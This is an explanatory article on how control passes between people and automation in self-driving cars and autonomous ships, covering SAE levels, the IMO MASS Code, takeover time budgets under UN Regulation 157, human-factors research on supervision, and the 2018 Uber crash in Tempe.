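# Human control of self-driving vehicles and autonomous ships: handover, override and lockout

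## Who controls a self-driving car or an autonomous ship

In a self-driving vehicle or an autonomous ship, software does some or all of the work of a driver or bridge crew. People are usually still involved. Someone may sit at the wheel, either watching the road or reading, advise the software from an office in another city, or steer a ship from a desk ashore. Control passes between these people and the software, sometimes several times in one trip, and these handovers can fail.

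Shipping and road standards treat the word "control" differently. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), usually called the MASS Code, was issued by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping. It defines control broadly, as "purposeful action on or in a process, to meet specified objectives". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the well-known "levels" of automation for road vehicles, lists "control" among its deprecated terms. It divides driving into smaller tasks, so that one can ask who performs each one.

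### Control as a loop

Whoever controls a vehicle repeatedly senses the surroundings, decides what to do, acts and checks the result. IMO's definition of a "control action" covers nearly the same steps (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and implementing the decision). The "agent" responsible for these steps may be a human or a computer.

A person is *in the loop* when the software cannot complete the control loop without them, as when it proposes a change of course and waits for an officer to accept it. A person is *on the loop* when the software completes the loop by itself while they supervise and can intervene. The supervisor still does the checking, and must do enough of the sensing to check effectively. A person *out of the loop* performs none of the steps, though they may still have a duty to return to the loop.

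The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" fit tasks better than whole vehicles. If a car steers and brakes by itself while the driver looks out for hazards, she is on the loop for steering but still in the loop for spotting hazards, because the software may miss one and nobody else is looking.

### The SAE levels, and the line between Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International bases its levels on the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing the destination. Features at Levels 1 and 2 perform part of the task, while those at Levels 3 to 5 perform all of it and are the only ones that count as an automated driving system (ADS). The human duties in the table follow *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart from PAVE, an American public-education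 group.

| Level | What the feature does | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Steers, or else brakes and accelerates | Drive, and supervise the feature constantly |
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Drive, and supervise the feature constantly |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task under limited conditions | Drive when the feature requests it |
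| 4 | Performs the whole driving task under limited conditions, and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself | Nothing while the feature is on |
| 5 | Does the same under all conditions | Nothing while the feature is on |

SAE International uses the term "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but people commonly use it for Level 2 as well, where the software does enough of the driving to tempt a driver to look away.

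In a slow motorway queue, Level 2 and Level 3 cars can both hold the lane and keep their distance, but they differ in who has to notice that something is wrong. At Level 2, the driver has that duty all the time. The table of duties reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* also has the driver perform the entire driving task immediately, "whenever required or desired". According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, the person in a Level 3 car has no obligation to watch the road or supervise the feature, but a licensed driver must remain available to resume driving. SAE International calls that person the "fallback-ready user".

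Under SAE International's standard, how soon a driver must respond to a fault depends on the level of automation. If a camera fails in a Level 1 steering feature, the feature may show a message and switch itself off at the same moment, and the driver must steer at once. If a radar fails in a Level 3 system, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds. SAE International does not count a brief lapse in a Level 1 or 2 feature as a system failure if it comes from a known design limit, because the driver is responsible for covering such lapses.

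At Level 3, the driver can stop watching the road but must take over when the system asks. How good this trade-off is depends heavily on the length of the "several seconds", which SAE International does not specify. A Level 3 system may also be able to stop safely by itself in some places, such as where there is a clear hard shoulder, but it becomes a Level 4 system only if it can do so whenever the need arises within its design conditions.

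In this scheme, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one road and at Level 4 on another. The level depends on the role for which the manufacturer designed the system, not on what the person actually does. Under the standard, someone who falls asleep while a Level 2 feature steers is still the driver. A level does not certify safety, because the standard sets no requirements for the systems it classifies.

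### The conditions for which engineers design a system

Every level below 5 is limited to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. For a Level 3 feature, the ODD might be dense traffic on a motorway, and for a Level 4 taxi it might be the mapped centre of one city. For a ship, it may include a sea area, a maximum wind speed and a maximum wave height. The two standard reasons for a car's system to give up the driving task are leaving the ODD and a failure in the system or the vehicle.

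IMO defines an ODD slightly differently, applying it to a single system on board and including internal events, such as a component failure, as well as weather and geography. The ship as a whole has an "operational envelope", which describes its capabilities and limitations. When an autonomous system leaves its ODD, the ship enters a "degraded state", in which it can continue its voyage if the rest of the ship can compensate. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. Until it does, it is in an "unsafe state". The car standard doesn't have these two tiers, probably because a ship has many more systems that can substitute for one another and usually has more time to respond.

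### How ships divide the work

The IMO's MASS Code treats each ship function separately instead of assigning levels of autonomy. It defines a "mode of operation" by whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether anyone is on board.

Conventional crewed ships, at one end of the range, can have a good deal of automation. A ship becomes a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) when autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the onboard crew would otherwise perform. An autopilot or an automated engine room is not enough. In remote operation, people perform some or all of those functions from outside the ship, typically from a remote operations centre (ROC), with or without a crew aboard. In autonomous operation, the ship's systems determine what to do under specified conditions without human intervention, whether or not people are on board.

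The International Maritime Organization (IMO) divides navigation into four functions: planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collision and grounding, and executing the route. On a single ship, any of these may be autonomous or remote while the others are not, and the mix can change between harbour and open sea. The operator therefore has to write down who or what performs each function, who supervises it, and where each of them is.

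Every maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre (ROC), but should be on board if anyone else is. A ship can have several masters during a voyage, but only one at a time. Even an autonomous ship therefore has someone who is supervising it or can step in. A Level 4 car may have no such person, because SAE International allows designers to prevent the occupants from taking over at all.

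### A commute and a voyage

An invented commute shows different ways of gaining and losing control. Anna's car has a Level 2 feature for main roads, a Level 3 feature for motorway jams, and a Level 4 feature for the centre of her city. On the main road, she turns on the Level 2 feature and watches the road. When a van drifts towards her, she brakes, and the system yields to her braking. This is an **override**, because she has taken control of a function that the system was operating.

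On the motorway the traffic thickens, she turns on the Level 3 feature, and she picks up a newspaper. Ten minutes later roadworks appear, which lie outside the feature's ODD. The car sounds a takeover request with eight seconds in hand, and she looks up and takes the wheel. That is a **handover**, and the eight seconds are its time budget. Had she fainted, the car would have slowed and stopped by itself, a **fallback**. (The road standard uses that word more loosely, so that Anna's own return to the wheel would count as one, while it files an emergency stop after an unanswered request under "failure mitigation strategy".)

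After the roadworks, Anna presses the button again and goes back to her newspaper. But the jam has cleared, so the car has engaged its Level 2 feature, which requires her to watch the road. She believes the car is doing that for her, a mistake called **mode confusion**. A chime makes her look up in time.

The Level 4 feature is driving the car in the city centre when a removal lorry blocks the lane. The car stops, and an operator in an office looks at its camera images and confirms that it may pass on the left. The software then drives the car past the lorry. This is **remote assistance**, which does not include the driving task, the fallback or any immediate safety-critical intervention, according to the vocabulary published by BSI (2023), the British standards body. If the operator had steered the car past the lorry herself, she would have been driving remotely. According to Connected Automated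 Driving's *Remote driving* (2025), a remote driver has the authority to overrule the automated driving system (ADS) on steering and speed.

On the way home, at Level 2 again, the car ahead stops suddenly. Anna sees it and pulls at the wheel, but a fault keeps the steering motor working against her until there is no room left to steer clear. She is paying attention and knows which mode the car is in. This is an example of **lockout**, in which a person needs control and cannot get it in time.

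The same events look different on a hypothetical container ship with nobody aboard. An operator in a remote operations centre (ROC) steers it out of harbour, then switches to the autonomous navigation system and supervises. When fishing boats cross the bow, he overrides the system and steers the ship himself from forty miles away. At midnight a second ROC takes over from the first. This handover is between two groups of people, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) wants the incoming master to have enough time to understand the situation before taking responsibility.

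The new operator might think collision avoidance is running when the ship is only following its planned route. This mode confusion may last for hours before anything happens. If she then notices a ferry ahead and orders a turn, she is locked out, because the ship still accepts commands only from the first centre, where the desk is now empty. If the satellite link then drops, the ship should go into its fallback state, perhaps by slowing down and holding its position clear of traffic. The MASS Code's definitions cover only remote operation, in which people outside the ship operate its functions, and have no equivalent of remote assistance.

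### What is in service, and which rules apply

Driverless taxis already operate in some cities, including Waymo's in San Francisco, but they are still far from being ordinary traffic everywhere. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* noted that the rules of June 2026 came a decade after early forecasts of widespread automated driving had failed. Fully crewless or remotely operated ships are fewer still. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), which announced the MASS Code, gave no count of them but described them as "currently limited" in number, with successful trials increasing.

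IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code as resolution MSC.595(111) at its 13 to 22 May 2026 session. The Code has applied since 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory, and most of its provisions use "should". According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. It does not apply to warships. In December 2026, the committee is to work on a framework for the next phase, which is to gather experience with the Code. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

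The rules for road vehicles come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems and amended about ninety existing regulations, in some cases to accommodate vehicles without driver controls. One text is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement. Member countries may then write it into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The other is draft UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It covers categories including passenger cars, buses and goods vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

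Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) and other press accounts from the summer predicted that the regulation would enter into force within about a month. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a longer timetable. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July and notified member countries on 30 July, and they have six months from the notification to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation is considered adopted and enters into force the same day, probably at the end of January 2027. Until then, Regulation 185 remains a draft. The MASS Code will remain voluntary for years after that.

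## Handover from the system to a person

The main international rules on handing a moving car back to its driver cover only automated lane keeping systems, because Draft Regulation 185 is not yet law. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the requirements for these systems, which keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods while the driver does something else. They may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and the two directions of traffic are physically separated, mostly motorways.

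The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. Its first version limited the systems to 60 km/h. In June 2022 the World Forum adopted a proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), to raise the limit to 130 km/h, and the change took effect on 4 January 2023. The system may be used above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself while bringing itself to a stop.

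### A planned and an unplanned handover

Suppose Anna, the commuter from the earlier example, is reading at 130 km/h as her exit approaches. The exit was already known when she switched the system on, so it is a "planned event". The car must issue its takeover request early enough that it can stop before the exit if she never responds. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before braking, and it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the car covers 361 m in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 163 m. If the car holds its speed while it waits, the request must come at least 524 m before the exit.

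An "unplanned event" is one that the system could not know about in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The car has to issue the request as soon as it detects the event, however close the event is. If its sensors detect roadworks 300 m ahead, it will reach them in 8.3 seconds at full speed. It may slow down in the meantime, and gentle braking of about 1.2 m/s² would extend the time to 10 seconds. The car must also issue a request immediately if it detects a failure that stops it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

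The driver can also trigger a takeover request by leaving the seat for more than a second or unbuckling the seat belt. The car has to keep checking that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking and head movements. If it can't confirm this from the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it has to issue a takeover request.

Once a request starts, the same minimum sequence applies to planned and unplanned events.

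| Time since the request began | What the car has to do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual warning, together with a sound, a warning the driver can feel, or both; switch off built-in screens that the driver is using for other activities; keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Step up the warning, and include one the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Start to stop by itself if the driver has not taken over |

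The rule on screens covers only the ones built into the car. Anna has to put down her newspaper, or her own phone, herself.

The driver can take over by pressing the off switch, or by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. She can also simply take hold of the wheel, but then the system has to confirm that she is attentive before it releases control. It may count her as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or if her head movements are mainly directed towards driving.

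When the system releases control, it must notify the driver. It must not switch automatically to a lesser feature that keeps steering or controlling the speed. This ban removes one source of mode confusion. The system may fade out its steering corrections while the driver gets used to steering again, and safety functions such as emergency braking stay on.

### What the ten seconds mean

The system has to keep driving and deal with whatever happens throughout the request, rather than let go when the 10 seconds are up. If a load falls from a lorry and comes to rest 100 m ahead of Anna's car when it is travelling at 130 km/h, stopping in that distance takes braking of about 6.5 m/s². The United Nations treats anything above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The system has to perform such a manoeuvre itself, without relying on Anna to look up from her newspaper, and it may delay releasing control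 until the danger has passed.

Severe failures are an exception. If the car loses its power supply or its brakes fail, it may begin its stop immediately, and it only has to "aim at" enabling a safe transition to the driver. Anna could then have far less than 10 seconds. The car would also be harder to drive, because the regulation defines a severe vehicle failure as one that would affect manual driving too.

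Draft Regulation 185 relies less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a "safety case" (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* reproduces this explanation, which Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, gave the World Forum in March 2026.

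If that approach also governs takeover requests, a manufacturer will have to justify its time budget for the people who will actually be in the car, then check that justification against what happens on the road. This could be stricter or laxer than a fixed 10 seconds, depending on how demanding the approval authorities are. The new draft also covers where the user is looking, and a May 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), corrects the wording of a paragraph on gaze directed to the area relevant to the driving task. The drafters were still changing the fallback requirements shortly before the vote in June.

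### When has a driver taken over?

Whether 10 seconds is enough depends on what the driver must achieve in that time. The handover could count as complete when she puts her hands on the wheel, when she first does something deliberate, when she has steady control of the car, or when she understands what is going on around her.

The time drivers take to put their hands on the wheel is usually the shortest of these times and probably the least informative. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers in Level 3 driving. It cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready varied little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex.

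Time to first action ends with the driver's first conscious input to the steering or the pedals. Researchers generally detect this input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. The international standard defines takeover time as the time from the request to "the start of manual driving", which researchers have taken to mean either hands on the wheel or first action. Two papers can therefore report different takeover times for the same behaviour. Liang and colleagues used first action and excluded studies with other definitions.

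The driver's first action may be a bad one. A startled driver might wrench the wheel after 2 seconds, then take much longer to get the car running straight at a sensible speed. Time to stable driving includes this correction, so a handover can go badly even when the time to first action is short.

The time a driver takes to understand the scene is harder to measure, because the car's movement doesn't show when she has understood it. The International Maritime Organization defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings and the state of the relevant systems, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The definition is for ships, but it also works for roads. A driver who brakes at the sight of traffic cones has perceived them, but she may not yet have worked out that her lane is closing or that the lorry beside her is about to move over.

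Regulation 157's conditions for release cover the driver's hands, eyes and inputs to the controls. They do not test whether the driver understands the situation, and it is hard to see how a car could test this in a few seconds.

### What the studies measured

Liang and colleagues draw on a meta-analysis of takeover times by Zhang and colleagues (2019), which pooled 520 cases. The mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 98 m in the average time and about 715 m in the longest mean time.

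Some of this spread comes from the situation. Liang and colleagues tabulate 28 experimental conditions from three studies. In one of the studies, by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds for the young drivers, less than dense traffic did. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between young and old drivers, but Li and colleagues (2018), who had their participants read, measured 3.61 seconds for younger drivers and 4.33 seconds for older ones.

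The form of the request also affects how quickly drivers respond. Yoon and colleagues (2019) tested visual, audible and vibrating signals, alone and in combination. Drivers who were watching a video took between 2.18 and 2.42 seconds to respond to a single signal, and between 1.88 and 2.05 seconds to respond to a combination. They responded no faster to all three signals together than to the best pair. Drivers on the phone were slower than those watching a video whatever the signal, even though a conversation leaves the eyes free.

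These results give some support to Regulation 157's requirement for at least two kinds of signal from the start. They also suggest that the escalation to a stronger warning at four seconds mainly helps slower drivers, since the average driver had already acted by then in nearly all of the 28 conditions.

Subtracting 3 seconds from 10 doesn't show that a driver has 7 seconds to spare, because drivers hurry when they have to. In 26 of the 28 conditions the takeover was highly urgent, meaning that drivers faced an immediate risk of collision or were told to react as fast as possible. Zhang and colleagues found that people given longer time budgets generally took longer to take over, and did it better. Takeover time therefore depends partly on the time budget, so a designer can't apply a time measured in an emergency to a calmer handover.

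Evidence from real cars suggests shorter takeover times, but it is hard to interpret. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. From these data, Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's average, and warn that simulator results may not carry over to real driving. But manufacturers commonly test their prototypes with trained drivers who are already watching the road, which could explain much of the gap. Anna, reading her newspaper, is more like the people in the experiments than these trained drivers.

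### Why the average is the wrong basis for a time budget

Takeover times are usually right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a minority taking much longer. Liang and colleagues cite Eriksson and Stanton (2017) and Zhang's meta-analysis, among others, for this pattern. If a manufacturer sets the time budget at the mean, a large share of drivers will exceed it.

The older readers in Li's study took a mean of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed curve, half of them would have taken over within 4.0 seconds, but a budget equal to the mean would have been too short for about 42%. A budget of 8 seconds, like the one Anna had at the roadworks, would have been too short for about 4%, and one of 10 seconds for slightly more than 1%. If a fleet of cars issued a million such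 requests a year with a 10-second budget, about 12,000 responses would be late. Under Regulation 157, the car would begin to stop by itself in each of these cases, which is much better than giving up control but still undesirable on a motorway.

A better method is to decide what share of drivers may miss the deadline and then set the time budget from the slow end of the distribution. But the slow end has few data points. In an experiment with 30 participants, the slowest 5% is one or two people. Participants also know that they are in an experiment, and few of them will have spent months getting used to a system that hardly ever needs them. The loss of attention that builds up before a request, covered in the next section, probably makes the slow end longer in real driving.

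When a request comes very late, even drivers who react quickly have no chance to avoid a collision. A request one second before a collision leaves 36 m at 130 km/h. The lowest mean in the 28 conditions was 1.88 seconds. Even at 0.69 seconds, the bottom of Zhang's range, the car would have about 0.3 seconds to respond to the driver's first input. A crash record could then correctly show that a person was driving at impact, even though she never had enough time to control the car.

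### Why not simply give drivers longer?

Giving drivers more time to take over helps up to a point. In the studies Liang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with little time tend to overreact, while those with more time drive more steadily and have fewer accidents. Beyond that point the benefits level off. If the request comes very early, the driver looks up, sees nothing wrong and may take it for a false alarm. If she learns to ignore requests as a result, the extra time has made her less safe.

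Liang and colleagues describe the relationship as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget rises above the time that the driver needs and get worse again when it becomes unnecessarily long. They propose an adaptive time budget:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would estimate how long this driver needs to take over in the current traffic, and add a margin. A driver watching a film in dense traffic would get an earlier request than one watching an empty road.

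The idea seems right to me for planned handovers, where the car can choose the moment, but it is less clear that it will work when something unexpected happens. The car cannot ask the driver to take over before it detects the problem, so the range of its sensors limits the time available, however much the driver needs. Slowing down would help, because a distance that takes 10 seconds to cover at 130 km/h takes 13 seconds at 100 km/h. The car could also drive more slowly from the start whenever it predicts that its driver would be slow to respond, though I doubt that this would be popular with buyers.

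The prediction is another weak point. An estimate of a driver's average response time would again leave too little time when she responds slowly. The car would need to predict how slow she might plausibly be, and the buffer would have to cover the errors in that prediction. Liang and colleagues present the inverted U as a qualitative pattern, without a general formula for its peak, and say that adaptive budgets need further investigation.

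### Calling the master to the bridge

A large ship's crew has to start an avoiding manoeuvre much earlier than a car's driver does, because the ship turns and stops far more slowly and may be longer than 154 m. That is about the distance a ship covers in 20 seconds at 15 knots, and less than half the distance a car at 130 km/h covers in 10 seconds. On some ships, the person who has to take over may be asleep in a cabin when the request comes.

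Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), looked for evidence on conventional ships. When the officer on watch has difficulty, he calls the master to the bridge. To the master, the ship has been running by itself until then, and he has to find out what is wrong and take charge. This resembles one possible design for an autonomous ship, in which a small crew stays on board without keeping a constant watch and responds when the system calls. Engineers already work this way on ships with unattended engine rooms, where the duty engineer can rest in his quarters.

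The researchers sent an online questionnaire to shipping companies and seafarers' associations, and 47 qualified master mariners completed it. The masters estimated how long they took to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The average was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call. More experienced masters did not report shorter times.

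The survey also covered particular events, and here the respondents estimated how much time had been available:

| Call to the bridge | Average time to take over | Average time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

On these averages, the masters had 5 minutes or more to spare. But the objection to averages applies at sea too, because a master who needs 10 minutes in an emergency would be too late in a typical stressful case. The masters took about as long to respond to the most stressful calls as to the others, probably because they always hurry and learn how urgent the problem is only when they reach the bridge.

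Masters most often named collision avoidance as the most stressful type of situation. Since masters are usually the best navigators on board and have dealt with many such encounters, Wróbel and colleagues suspect that the officers on watch had called them too late. If so, late handovers happen between people as well as between machines and people.

The evidence is limited because the masters were recalling events from memory, perhaps years later in some cases, and nobody timed them. Only 37 of the 47 answered every question, and the researchers say the sample is hardly representative of the world's masters. I would trust the order of magnitude (minutes, compared with seconds for a car driver) more than the exact figures.

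Even so, a ship at 15 knots travels about 1.3 km in 2.9 minutes. If the ship needs 2 km to stop and its master needs those 2.9 minutes to take over, the system would have to call the master at least 3.3 km before a stationary hazard. For a master who needs 10 minutes, the distance rises to 6.6 km. If the hazard is another ship coming the other way at the same speed, the gap closes twice as fast.

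An operator in a remote operations centre (ROC) should be quicker, because he is already sitting near the controls. Wróbel and colleagues mention studies that put the time for a safe takeover at around 20 seconds or more for a person already in the control room. The operator still has to work out what is happening, and to do that he may need to put aside work for another ship.

### "Ample time" in the MASS Code

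The International Maritime Organization's MASS Code recommends giving the onboard crew or remote operator "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control (Part II, paragraph 8.7.4), but it sets no minimum time for handover. Under a separate provision on software, people should be able to take over in a time frame that "minimizes risk and disruption to ongoing operations".

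Any single handover time written into the Code would be too short for some ships or uselessly long for others. The same ship may have an hour before anything happens in mid-ocean but a few minutes in a crowded strait. The time the person needs also depends on whether they are at a desk ashore, on the bridge or in bed.

Under the Code, the company seeking approval and the flag state's administration decide what "ample" means for each ship. The administration examines the ship's concept of operations and its risk assessment, but two administrations could reach quite different answers for similar ships. It would help if administrations asked for the slowest plausible response time in each phase of the voyage, with evidence from timed drills, instead of accepting an average.

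The Code also recommends that the people responsible for managing the ship's operations "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task. Read strictly, this seems to rule out a resting master who needs 10 minutes to reach the bridge, unless the system can keep the ship safe for those 10 minutes. The system's limits would then have to depend on where the master is. While he sleeps, it might be allowed to navigate alone in open water but not in a strait.

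"Sufficient information" may be harder to provide than ample time. In the most stressful calls that the masters described to Wróbel and colleagues, the officer on watch handed over effectively in 27 of 37, while the masters rated the bridge's automatic messages and alarms as effective in only 18. An officer can tell the master in one sentence that the fishing boat on the left has been behaving oddly for ten minutes. On an autonomous ship with an empty bridge, the person taking over would at first have only the information the automation provided.

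## Why supervisors intervene late

A takeover request signals when the driver needs to act. Someone supervising a Level 2 car or a prototype may get no request, because the software has not detected the object the vehicle is about to hit. She then has to spot the danger herself, while supervising a system that rarely needs her to intervene.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why people supervise automation badly is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

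1. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, which usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. A takeover tends to come when something has already gone wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary running does.
3. People keep up their skill, their knowledge of the process and their sense of its present state by running it themselves.
4. After about half an hour of watching something that hardly ever changes, people stop paying effective attention, however motivated they are.
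5. The more reliable the automation is, the less a person has to do and the less there is to see.

Better automation therefore makes the person a worse backup. Bainbridge described this as a paradox, in which automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is running the process.

She saw a further difficulty in checking the computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Drivers are in the same position, since they see what the car does but not how its software has classified the objects ahead. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. For instance, an autopilot may compensate for a failing rudder and hold the ship on course until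 it no longer can.

Bainbridge's remedies included audible alarms, regular spells of manual control and practice on simulators. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training. An airline or a shipping company could act on that advice, but a car buyer usually gets an owner's manual and perhaps a demonstration at the dealership.

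The argument doesn't show that automation makes a plant or a road more dangerous overall, because a poor backup matters less if the system seldom needs it.

### What happens to a person who only watches

*Vigilance decrement* is the decline in a person's ability to notice rare events as a watch goes on. Bainbridge took her half hour from Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies. But people can miss rare hazards even without a long watch, according to an experiment cited in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) showed people brief clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. Participants missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. When Wolfe and colleagues (2019) put hazards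 in half the scenes, younger people reached 80% accuracy after about a quarter of a second of footage, and older people after a little under half a second. The comparison is rough because the designs differ, but a driver on a quiet motorway is much closer to the 1% condition.

*Complacency* means watching a system less closely than its limits require, because it has worked well so far. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things with the system on, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. These are self-reports, but Reagan and colleagues (2025) studied behaviour. As Bainbridge's fifth premise predicts, their drivers did considerably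 more unrelated tasks with a manufacturer's later system, which steered for longer without a break, than with its earlier one.

*Loss of situation awareness* means no longer knowing what is going on around the vehicle or inside the system. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who looks up from a screen has to do this in a second or two. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), a hazard began to develop only after drivers had looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before a potential collision. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often. All of them were driving manually, so the delay came from looking away and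 not from automation.

*Loss of skill* is the hardest of the four to demonstrate for drivers. Bainbridge cited studies, reviewed by Edwards and Lees (1974), in which experienced plant operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshot and then overcorrected. She inferred that an expert who only monitors will gradually perform more like a beginner. However, the studies compared experts with beginners and did not follow anyone through years of disuse. Most owners of Level 2 cars still drive themselves for part of every trip, so any decline is probably slow. The worry seems more serious at sea. Bainbridge feared that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. The same could happen if remote operations centres began to hire people who had never stood a watch on a bridge.

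### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to develop an automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the software to drive the whole test route, but because the system was unfinished, the company put an operator at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her duties were much the same as those of a Level 2 driver.

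The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video from an inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
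| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", always outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, and holds back from braking for one second | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
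| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her movement. Although she was walking steadily across the road, the software therefore kept treating her as a new object, either stationary or travelling along the next lane.

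When the software finally predicted that the pedestrian would be in the car's path, the car was about 22 metres away from her and travelling at 43 mph. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², and at that rate the car needed about 27 metres to stop. Because braking within the cap could not prevent the collision, Uber had designed the system not to brake hard at all, even to reduce the force of the impact. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly.

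Uber added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the software would check whether the hazard was real, or the operator would take over. But the software didn't alert her when the second began, so the design depended on her already watching, with her hands hovering over the wheel as company rules required.

The operator, whom prosecutors later charged, was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, during her first lap of the route. Nothing happened that time, and after a few laps like that a supervisor can come to believe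 that looking away is safe.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible interference between radars. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a standard car of the same model, which either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and left Volvo's systems on, so the interference does not seem to have been hard to prevent.

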